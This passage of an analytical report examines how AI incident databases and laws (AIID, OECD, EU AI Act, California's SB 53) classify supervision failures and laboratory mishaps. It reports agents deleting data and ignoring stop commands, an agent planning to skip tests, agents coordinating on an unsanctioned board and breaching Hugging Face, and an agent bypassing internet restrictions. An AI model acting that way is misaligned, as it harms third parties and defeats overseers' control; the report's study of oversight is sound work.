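Prosecutors treated Uber and its operator, Vasquez, differently. In March 2019 a county attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, as quoted in *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019). She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that Polk did not explain her reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona (Meyer, 2019).

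Vasquez lost her job when Uber closed its Tempe operation. In September 2020 prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, The Independent reports. If she completed it, a court could reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour.

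In criminal law, at least, the blame fell on the nearest human, as Elish would expect. The case is weaker evidence that the blame was misplaced. Vasquez was watching a television show when she was supposed to be watching the road, and she could probably have prevented the death if she had been paying attention. A crime may also be much harder to prove against a company with more than 1,000 employees in its self-driving division than against one driver on video. Without Polk's reasons, nobody outside her office can tell whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that she couldn't prove a crime.

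Timing also mattered, because Polk cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on the company's safety culture. By then, investigators had already disclosed that the automatic braking was off and that Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The article describes the car as Level 3, an industry category in which the car drives and a person takes over on request. This car made its request 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. But Uber had told its operators to watch the road constantly, with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Under those instructions, Vasquez had several seconds to respond.

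### The Tesla crash near Williston

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to Wang and colleagues, Autopilot was engaged for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, although the car gave him seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it.

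The position of the driver's hands and the warnings don't prove that he wasn't watching the road. A driver can look ahead with both hands in their lap, or hold the wheel while reading a message. The NTSB, as quoted by Raji and Dobbe, found that Tesla's monitoring of the driver's contact with the wheel was not effective in keeping him engaged. It also found that the car didn't recognise the impending crash, so it neither slowed down nor sounded a collision warning.

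Complacency is a more natural explanation here than in Mackworth's experiment, where attention fell within an hour, because the driver had long experience with Autopilot. Each uneventful journey gave him another reason to trust the system, although the next one could present a situation it couldn't handle. Raji and Dobbe describe him as bewildered and terrified in the final moments, but he may never have seen the lorry, since the NTSB attributes the crash partly to inattention.

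The NTSB included overreliance on automation in the probable cause of the Williston crash. For the Tempe crash, it gave distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's failure to deal with complacency as a contributing factor. One reason may be that the Tempe investigators had video of the operator and knew what had distracted her. Better evidence about a person's conduct can make that conduct more prominent in the official cause, even when the weakness in supervision is similar.

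Wang and colleagues describe the Tesla driver's habit as dependency and place it in a category that also covers people's attachment to companion chatbots. Someone searching their incidents for failed supervision would have to know to check that category to find this case.

### Amazon and "user error"

The deletion by Amazon's Kiro agent in December 2025 raises the same question. Wang and colleagues explain that Kiro could skip the required second approval because it was working with the engineer's elevated access. The deletion was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

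Their account is second-hand, drawn from press reports. The Financial Times first reported the story in February 2026, citing unnamed Amazon employees. Amazon publicly disputed it, blaming user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. The company said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem, and that the disruption affected only one service in one region.

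In both accounts, somebody had access that was too broad, and the usual check did not stop a destructive change. The accounts differ on what to call the cause. As Amazon says, a person with the same access could have deleted the same environment, but whether the agent mattered depends on how likely an engineer would have been to do it. An engineer who had to type the command might have paused before deleting a live environment to fix a bug.

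"User error" is also a puzzling name for misconfigured access controls, because the company, rather than the engineer who chooses to give a task to an agent, decides who may change its live systems and how many people must approve. Amazon responded with a stricter review process, which suggests that the weakness lay at least partly in the organisation. The engineer may still have done something wrong. To judge that, an investigator would need to know who set the permissions, whether the engineer knew that Kiro would inherit them, and whether anybody saw the planned deletion before it happened. Neither Amazon's reply nor the press coverage answers all of these questions.

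The sign-off was a form of human supervision, and it failed whether Amazon's description or the press's is correct. An incident database that accepted Amazon's description might record the case as a configuration mistake and leave it out of a count of supervision failures, while one that relied on the press might record it as an agent out of control.

### The supervisor who could not stop the agent

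Early in 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. Wang and colleagues recount that it began deleting messages in bulk and continued even though she repeatedly told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue noticed the problem and tried to intervene, so inattention doesn't explain the loss. She sent her commands to stop through the same channel as her ordinary instructions, so they could work only if the agent followed them. They failed, and she was able to stop the agent only by shutting down the program itself.

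She nevertheless blamed herself in public. By her account, she had told the agent to ask before acting, but her inbox was so large that the agent compressed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction. She called the episode a rookie mistake and said that weeks of good results on a small test inbox had made her overconfident. This closely matches the complacency research, except that her trust affected how much access she gave the agent rather than how closely she watched it.

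An editor who relied on the user's own verdict would record the incident as her mistake. This is partly right, since she chose to connect the agent to an inbox she cared about. But a product that accepts a stop command and keeps deleting is also at fault. Her expertise makes it hard to argue that a better-informed user would have been safe.

### Two counts of failed intervention

Wang and colleagues use two labels for incidents in which a problem becomes visible but people fail to stop it. "No timely intervention" means that nobody had a meaningful chance to act before the harm. It applies to 60 incidents, 54 of them at high autonomy. "Intervention or handoff failure" means that somebody tried to stop the system or take over and failed. It applies to 42 incidents, 17 of them at high autonomy.

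Together, the two labels cover between 60 and 102 incidents, depending on how many incidents have both. The figure of 54 out of 60 is consistent with agents often finishing an action before anyone can react, but journalists may also have more reason to report such cases.

Some of these incidents had no supervisor in the usual sense. For example, nobody had the job of checking each notification when Apple's software sent out a news summary announcing the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place. Vasquez was a supervisor, but neither label fits her well because she wasn't looking while the failure developed. The two labels are useful for identifying incidents that "human error" explains poorly, but they leave out most supervisors who simply missed the problem.

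### The gap in CSETv0

In the AI Incident Database's CSETv0 labels, a person oversaw the system's actions in 36 of the 100 incidents, but only 16 incidents have the assurance label, which marks failures of supervision. That number seems low if supervision fails whenever a supervised system does harm.

The published page doesn't show how many incidents had both labels. The possibilities range widely:

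| Incidents with both labels | Supervised incidents without "assurance" | "Assurance" incidents outside the supervised group |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 |
| 0 | 36 | 16 |

At least 20 supervised incidents therefore lack the assurance label, but they are not necessarily unrecorded supervision failures. Coders classed 15 of the 100 incidents as near misses, and an accident can become a near miss when a person steps in at the last moment. Other supervisors may be unable to detect the problem, like an editor who approves an automated translation without speaking the language.

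Another possible explanation is the name of the field. CSETv0 records causative factors *within the AI system*, and a driver looking at a phone isn't within the system. A coder who believed that the driver could have taken control at any time might reasonably leave out "assurance" and record only why the car made its error, so the driver's failure would have no label. The definition would also allow a coder who knew the complacency research to argue that people can't adequately control a system whose supervisors predictably stop watching.

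Rereading the 36 incidents would show which explanation is right. For each one, a coder would record whether the supervisor noticed the problem, had time to act and made an attempt to stop the system that worked. The coder could then separate successful supervision from the several ways it can fail.

### Negligence or an unworkable role

Some supervisors are negligent, and research on complacency shouldn't excuse all of them. The Tempe case strongly supports this point. Vasquez had completed Uber's three-week training, which covered pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber banned phones at the wheel, and she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her account was streaming the show by 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car entered a public road. Tiredness from watching the road for a long time can't explain a decision she made before she started watching it, although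 trust built up over earlier trips might.

The NTSB describes one of the operator's glances, which lasted 26.5 seconds, as "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". It also calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different remedies. Training or dismissal might deal with an operator who breaks the rules, while an operator whose attention drifts needs a different job or a device that detects when it does.

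Aviation safety specialists use a substitution test to judge individual mistakes. They ask whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent the next accident.

The test could excuse too much on its own. If every operator at a company watched television, they would all pass, even though they all knew the rule. A second comparison therefore uses operators who have strong reason to concentrate, because they know that someone is watching them and will test them with a staged failure.

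| Do closely watched operators catch the failure? | Do ordinary colleagues catch it? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The role is unworkable |
| Yes | No | The role is workable, but the company runs it badly |
| Yes | Yes | The individual was negligent |

The comparison has to reproduce the real job, including the length of the shift and the rarity of failures. A test in which the operator expects a staged pedestrian within ten minutes doesn't reproduce the job Vasquez had. Uber allowed its operators to drive for up to ten hours, with a break after at most four and a half hours. An operator should also count as catching a failure only if they prevent the harm, since noticing a pedestrian half a second before impact is not enough.

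Yue's case is closest to the first row. She was paying attention and saw the failure but couldn't stop it from her phone, so more diligence at that moment wouldn't have helped. If the NTSB is right that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, Tempe almost certainly doesn't belong in that row. It fits the second row, the third, or some mixture of them.

There is some evidence for the second. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Its checks were infrequent and usually followed a report, so the true number was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and in late 2017 Uber had rewarded her for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. But Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, so most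 of them may have done the job properly.

Uber's test cars already had cameras filming the operators, so the company could have reviewed a random sample of night-time trips to measure how long other operators looked down. If they typically looked down 3% of the time, Vasquez's 34% would point strongly to negligence, but if 25% was normal, dismissing her would have left the same risk in nearly every car.

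## Failures in training and testing that incident definitions leave out

The Tempe crash happened during a test, but it clearly counted as an incident because it killed a pedestrian on a public road. Most tests of AI systems run on a company's own computers. If a model misbehaves there without harming an outsider, the event usually falls outside the definitions of an incident that databases and laws use.

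Incident definitions that leave out failures in training and testing affect unsafe exploration more than the other problems on the 2016 list, because developers do most of their trial-and-error training before release. Such a definition can reduce the share of unsafe exploration failures that count as incidents to nearly zero, however many occur.

### What each definition requires

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts near harm as well as harm. According to Atherton and McGregor, a near-harm event could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. Editors also normally exclude benchmark failures and model errors confined to testing.

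The AI Incident Database can classify a danger that has not yet produced an event only as an "issue". For example, researchers showed that slight changes to street signs could fool image recognition software. The database does not count this as an incident because nobody has exploited the weakness.

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a death or a similarly grave version of one of these harms. The system doesn't have to be deployed, since training a model on proprietary material could infringe copyright before anyone uses the model.

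Perset and Aranda's definitions for the OECD class near misses as hazards, whereas the AIID counts them as incidents. Paeth and colleagues plan to align the AIID's "issues" with the OECD's hazards, but this difference would remain because the AIID does not class near misses as issues. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) follows the AIID in counting near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

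The EU AI Act has a narrower category, the serious incident. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company that supplies a high-risk system in the EU must report such an incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about it. The Act exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

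Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and many follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. The code covers a model's whole life, including training, and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer reporting a serious incident should include related data on near misses, but near misses alone don't require a report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that the code's third draft called for a root cause analysis of each incident, although the EU had not described how to conduct one.

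California's law is the most specific. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
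4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth kind of event, deception, is the only one that doesn't require harm, and it doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

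The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Must the system be deployed? | Who reports to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | No, near harm is enough | No, but editors normally exclude failures that stay inside a test | Anyone can submit a public source to the editors |
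| OECD incident | Yes | No | No duty to report; the OECD monitor collects news |
| OECD serious incident | Yes, and it must be serious | No | No duty to report |
| OECD hazard | No, if an incident could plausibly follow | No | No duty to report; the monitor collects news |
| EU AI Act serious incident | Yes | Yes, or in a real-world test | Supplier of a high-risk system to a national authority |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with some doubt about cybersecurity breaches | No | Developer to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
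| SB 53 critical safety incident | Yes, except for some deception of the developer | No | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services |

Under California's SB 53, a critical safety incident can involve a model that hasn't been deployed. The law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving an outsider access for evaluation, but its definition of a critical safety incident doesn't use the word. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law still leaves out most laboratory failures because they rarely kill or injure people or cause enormous losses.

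*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Illinois measure is SB 315. New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When the governor signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, much less than California allows. A shorter deadline doesn't require developers to report events that the definition excludes.

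### Three constructed events

Three invented cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a developer gives a model a programming task in a closed test, and the model alters the test so that its faulty program passes. In the second, a model in training gets into a university's server, looks at a list of files and leaves without changing anything. In the third, a model under test gets into a small company's server and deletes customer records, which costs the company $200,000.

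| Definition | Cheats in a closed test | Reaches an outside system, no damage | Damages a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Not an incident | Near harm if something external prevented damage; otherwise probably an issue | Incident |
| OECD | Hazard at most | Hazard | Incident, and serious if the damage is serious |
| EU AI Act | Not reportable | Not reportable | Probably not reportable, because the model is not on the market |
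| EU code of practice | Not reportable | Reportable only if it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach | Reportable if the damage or the breach is serious |
| SB 53 | Not reportable, unless the deception clause applies | Not reportable, unless the deception clause applies | Not reportable, unless the deception clause applies |

Several of these entries are debatable. Entering a server without permission could count as harm in itself, since the university would have to investigate and might have to rebuild the machine. Perset and Aranda treat an organisation's financial losses as harm to property, so an expensive investigation could make the second event an incident rather than a hazard.

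In the third event, the company has lost $200,000 because of a model that should never have reached its server. Nobody has been hurt, and California's $1 billion threshold is 5,000 times the loss. The developer therefore doesn't have to report the event to the state unless the model deceived the developer in the way the fourth clause describes.

Reward hacking is common enough in laboratories for researchers to study it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. The plan was visible in the agent's chain of thought, the text that a model produces while working through a problem, and is clear evidence of reward hacking. Incident databases would not normally record this case, and the public knows about it because researchers chose to publish it.

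Under the AIID's rule on safeguards, an agent's attempt to reach the internet does not count even as near harm if a closed test environment blocks it, because a built-in safeguard has worked. If two developers train models that behave equally unsafely, but only one developer's test environment contains its model, that model's behavior will be missing from the records.

### The breach of Hugging Face

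In 2026 some laboratory failures reached outside systems. In the largest known case, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of a large group of agents, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A smaller organisation without a capable security team might never have noticed the attack, which might then have remained unknown outside OpenAI, or even inside it.

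METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own account on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 had joined the attack. Human supervision during operation had plainly failed, and no single supervisor could have fixed this by reading faster, since even at one item a minute the reading would take about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks.

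METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The case somewhat resembles exploration, since the agents acted to learn something. But a burglar who breaks into an office to read a document also wants information, and that doesn't make the burglary exploration.

Reward hacking is the more natural label if the agents were trying to understand the scorer to get a higher score. The damage to Hugging Face was also a side effect, because the score did not account for the company's interests. A coder limited to one label would probably choose "cyberattack" instead.

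### Why California's law did not apply

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California told reporters the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That is easy to accept for most of the definition. The law associates cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, among other conduct, with catastrophic risk, but the breach caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage.

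The fourth clause comes closer to applying. Agents that were meant to be isolated communicated on a board that their developer didn't know about, which could count as getting round the developer's controls. The exemption for evaluations doesn't clearly apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the clause requires both deceptive techniques and a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deciding whether secret cooperation between agents meets those conditions takes judgement, and the state may have judged correctly.

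SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have covered the case. It would have required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own initiative, even if no harm followed. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks adopting the narrower one was a mistake.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" means the conduct need not cause actual harm. The proposal would cover many events like the second constructed case, but not cheating inside a closed test. It also concerns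 monitoring, which a company can do without telling anyone what it finds.

The public might learn little even about reportable incidents, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services only has to publish anonymised totals once a year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first report. That report could show no critical safety incidents for a year in which hundreds of agents attacked another company.

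That would be an awkward result for a law intended to produce evidence. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way for policymakers to learn about AI risks before committing to stricter rules, and concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials may learn about some laboratory failures that don't count as incidents. Those summaries are also confidential.

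### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model were involved. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

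Engadget writes that the models "broke out of their testing environments", which suggests that they defeated a barrier, whereas "misconfigured" suggests that the people who set up the tests left a way out. The difference affects how the incident is labelled. A model told to break into a practice target may treat every machine it can reach as part of the exercise. If it targeted real organisations only because it didn't know they were real, its action was a mistake, like the PocketOS agent's deletion of a production database that it took for test data. If it knew they were real and carried on because the task rewarded successful break-ins, the damage was a side effect.

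Neither version is much like unsafe exploration. The models' task was to attack something, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they attacked real organisations to find out what would happen.

Three to four months passed between the first of these evaluations and the disclosure. A count of spring incidents made in June would have missed all of them and needed revising in August. Developers may often report laboratory failures this late, because they have to discover the event, connect it with a test and decide to publish.

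### The training run stopped in September

The third case most resembles the second constructed event. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past restrictions on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

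The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both could have contributed. But a database editor might write a different record for each explanation, one about a single agent in training and the other about a series of events affecting public bodies.

The queries to the chatbot caused no known damage. The case is still the best candidate of the three for unsafe exploration, because it happened in training, where a successful trial can change what the model does later. It would match the 2016 description well if the agent was trying out routes to the internet and training then rewarded the one that worked. But if the agent already expected a chatbot to help with its task, it was using a shortcut. OpenAI could distinguish the two by checking what the agent had tried before and whether the query raised its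 reward.

| Case | Exploration | Side effect | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Only in a loose sense: the agents sought information about the scorer | Yes | Probably reward hacking; supervision in operation failed |
| Anthropic's evaluations | No sign of it | Yes, if the models knew the targets were real | People set up the tests wrongly |
| OpenAI training run | Possible | No known damage | The restrictions on internet access failed |

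### How the databases would count these cases

The Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic cases qualify for the AIID under Atherton and McGregor's rules. Each involves a specific event, an identifiable system and an organisation that suffered a breach. The exclusion for failures inside testing does not apply once the effects reach outsiders. The cases are also incidents under the OECD's definition, since unauthorised access to a company's systems at least costs it money.

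The number of records is less certain. The AIID's guide allows one record for a coordinated operation with the same participants, tools and aims, so the actions of the 700 agents at Hugging Face would normally count as one incident. The guide recommends separate records where different victims are independently documented, so Anthropic's July disclosure could produce one record or three, depending largely on how much the public knows about each organisation. A company that gives fewer details about the victims could have fewer recorded incidents.

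The September training run is a borderline case. If OpenAI's staff noticed the queries and intervened before any damage, it looks like near harm. But if an automatic monitor raised the alarm and stopped the run, an editor could file the event as an issue because a built-in safeguard had worked. The guide's definition of an AI system makes this harder to settle, because a system can include human operators and company procedures as well as the model. In the OECD's scheme, the event is fairly clearly a hazard.

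If the databases record all of these cases, they will gain a handful of incidents, probably labelled as hacking. They will omit nearly everything else that happened in the same laboratories during those months, including any unsafe trial that stayed inside a test environment.

### The case for requiring harm

One good reason for a harm threshold is that outsiders can check whether it has been met. An organisation whose data has been stolen can confirm the theft, and its records may show when and how it happened. Identifying a near miss requires a judgement about what would have happened under different circumstances. Paeth and colleagues note that even linking a system to actual harm involves a counterfactual, because an editor has to ask whether the harm would have occurred without the system. With a near miss, the harm is hypothetical too.

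When a system fails in a closed test, the developer usually holds all the evidence. The editors of a public database could not tell whether the developer's account left anything out, and they would have no victim to ask.

Workload is another reason incident definitions leave out these failures. Suppose a developer runs 10 million test tasks a year and its models try to exceed their permissions in 1 of every 1,000. If an official needs two hours to assess each of those 10,000 events, one developer's reports would take 20,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about ten people. Serious cases could easily get lost among the reports. These figures are invented, but the true number of such events could be much larger because developers deliberately run tests that provoke bad behaviour.

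Compulsory reporting could also discourage testing. A developer that tests thoroughly will find more failures than one that doesn't, so if the public counts each report against the company, the careless developer will look safer. SB 53's exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception avoids part of this problem.

### What aviation does with near misses

Aviation has faced the same objections for decades. It defines an accident as an event involving loss of life or substantial damage, and an incident as one that substantially raises the risk of an accident. McGregor's example is a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. By these definitions, many of the incidents in AI databases would be accidents, and aviation's incidents would often be near misses or hazards in AI terms.

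A 1974 plane crash showed why reports of near misses are worth sharing. TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

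The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to collect confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs the system. Its staff remove identifying details from the reports and issue warnings about hazards. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports.

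This answers part of the workload objection, since specialists can sort very many short reports and follow up only the important ones. It also answers the objection about verifiability, because unconfirmed reports are still useful for finding hazards that nobody had noticed, and a false report usually does little harm when it can't lead to a penalty. NASA doesn't confirm most reports, and it warns against using them to calculate how often something happens, because people choose whether to report.

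Near misses also make it easier to see whether a remedy works. Suppose that agents under test reach systems outside the test environment 300 times in a year, and that 1% of these events, or 3, cause harm. If a new safeguard halves the number of events, there will be about 150 the next year, of which 1 or 2 will cause harm. The fall from 300 to 150 is far too large to be chance, but a fall from 3 to 1 or 2 could easily happen with no improvement at all. Regulators who see only the harmful events might need many years of data to tell whether the safeguard worked, while those who also see the near misses can tell after one year.

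McGregor reports that air deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Near-miss reporting can account for only some of the decline, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved.

The comparison with aviation reporting has weaknesses. Pilots can report anonymously because there are many thousands of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so readers would know at once who wrote a report about 1,200 cooperating agents. Pilots also report their own mistakes in return for protection from a penalty, but an AI developer may fear bad publicity more than a fine, and reporting on its own product would help its competitors. Aviation experts know fairly well how descending below a safe altitude leads to a crash, while it is much less clear how often cheating in a closed test leads to harm once a model is in use.

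A confidential reporting system could show whether unsafe exploration and side effects occur regularly in training, which the public databases can't. It would not give a reliable rate unless developers also reported how many training runs and tests they carried out.

### The near misses already on record

The public databases exclude only some harmless failures. They contain some near misses, such as 15 of the 100 incidents with CSETv0 labels. According to the AI Incident Database, coders marked 41 of the others as having caused harm and could not tell for the remaining 44, so the true number of near misses among the 100 could be anywhere from 15 to 59.

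The share of near misses is still suspiciously low. There is about one recorded near miss for every three incidents with known harm, but near misses are probably far more common than harm. A car that runs a red light, for example, usually doesn't hit anyone. If there were ten near misses for every harmful incident, the 41 harmful incidents would correspond to 410 near misses, and the 15 on record would be less than 4% of them. Ten to one is a guess, but even at one to one, most near misses would be missing from the records unless many of the 44 unclear cases are near misses.

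An example from Paeth and colleagues suggests that near misses are recorded when people outside the developer can see them. In Incident 8 of the AI Incident Database (AIID), Uber's autonomous cars ran red lights in view of other people on the road. When a model tries something equally reckless in a closed test, only its developer can see it.

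## How one incident is coded under different schemes, and what reports leave out

Once an incident is in a database, the person classifying it still has to work out what kind of failure it was. Three of the best-known AI incidents are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Uber's fatal crash in Tempe and Replit's coding agent deleting a company's database. If the labels on these incidents don't identify unsafe exploration, side effects or oversight failures, the labels on obscure incidents probably won't either.

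### Labels for Tay, Uber and Replit

The AI Incident Database's records for Tay (*Incident 6*) and the Uber crash (*Incident 4*) each list four sets of codes applied to the incident. The table adds the failure modes of Wang and colleagues and the Agent Incident Registry of Kumar and colleagues. A dagger (†) marks the author's own coding, which applies a scheme's published definitions, or the plain meaning of a tag's name, to the known facts. For Tay and Uber, the daggered codes may differ from the database's own labels.

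| Scheme | Tay, 2016 | Uber crash, 2018 | Replit deletion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSETv0, cause | Specification, robustness, assurance | Specification, robustness, assurance† | Specification, assurance† |
| CSETv0, autonomy | Medium | Medium† | High† |
| CSETv1, harm | Intangible harm of special interest | No such intangible harm; tangible harm† | Tangible harm† |
| GMF, technical failure | Distributional bias, potential† | Generalization failure, known† | Unsafe exposure or access, potential† |
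| MIT, subdomain | 1.2, exposure to toxic content | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness† | 7.3, or 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals† |
| Wang and colleagues | Accumulated behavioural drift; low autonomy | Failure goes undetected; high autonomy† | Insufficient control; high autonomy |
| Kumar and colleagues | Before the registry's period; fully autonomous† | Before the registry's period; semi-autonomous or fully autonomous† | Semi-autonomous; realised harm |

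None of these labels refers specifically to unsafe exploration, negative side effects or scalable oversight. "Assurance" comes close to human supervision in operation, but it appears in the table alongside other causes. CSET's coders gave Tay all three causes that CSETv0 offers. Each is defensible, because Microsoft didn't want abusive tweets, hostile users prompted many of them, and nobody could have checked about 100 tweets a minute. But choosing all three doesn't narrow down the cause. The Uber crash could reasonably receive the same labels, even though Tay repeated insults and the car failed to recognise a pedestrian.

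The schemes differ most on autonomy. CSET's coders rated Tay's autonomy "medium", meaning that a person oversees the action resulting from the system's decision. Wang and colleagues rated it low, presumably because a user took part in each exchange. Kumar and colleagues use the posting bot Remoteli as their example of a fully autonomous system, because it selected and published text without a person approving each post. Tay worked in much the same way, so a coder who looks for a person checking its posts, rather than a person talking to it, would rate its autonomy high.

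CSET's "medium" rating is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Tay, none of which describes anyone approving tweets. Tay is presumably one of the 36 CSETv0 incidents in which a person supposedly oversaw the system's actions, so that figure may include systems that nobody was really supervising. Tay also has the assurance label, so the 36 supervised incidents and the 16 assurance incidents overlap.

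The MIT labels for Tay identify the AI system as the main cause of the harm and the harm as unintentional. But slides about the AI Incident Database on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, list Tay among security incidents, in which the AI system is the target. Each description fits part of the evidence, because users dictated many of the tweets and Tay composed others. A researcher who excluded security incidents from a count of accidents would therefore include Tay if they used the MIT labels, but not if they used the classification in the slides.

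In the Replit incident, "insufficient control" describes the user's position well, because Jason Lemkin had set a freeze and the agent did not respect it. The label doesn't indicate why the agent ran the commands, so it could apply to a side effect, a deliberate breach of the freeze or a mistaken command. Wang and colleagues present Replit as an example of this label, but their coders may have given the incident other labels too.

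### The facts each problem requires

To identify unsafe exploration, a coder needs to know whether the system was learning and why it chose the harmful action. To identify a side effect, the coder needs to know the system's objective or instruction and what would have happened without the action. To identify a failure of human supervision during operation, the coder needs to know what the supervisor could see and when, and how the supervisor could intervene. To identify a failure of scalable oversight, the coder needs to know how the developer judged the system's behaviour during training and whether a more careful judgement would have differed.

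| Fact | Tay | Uber crash | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the system learning from its actions? | Disputed | Apparently not, though engineers could use the recordings later | No sign of it |
| Why did it choose the action? | Clear for dictated tweets, disputed for others | Known in detail | Known only from the agent's own statements |
| What was the objective or instruction? | Known in outline | Partly known | A coding task, under a freeze |
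| What would have happened otherwise? | No abusive tweets | Estimated from simulations and reaction times | The database would have stayed intact |
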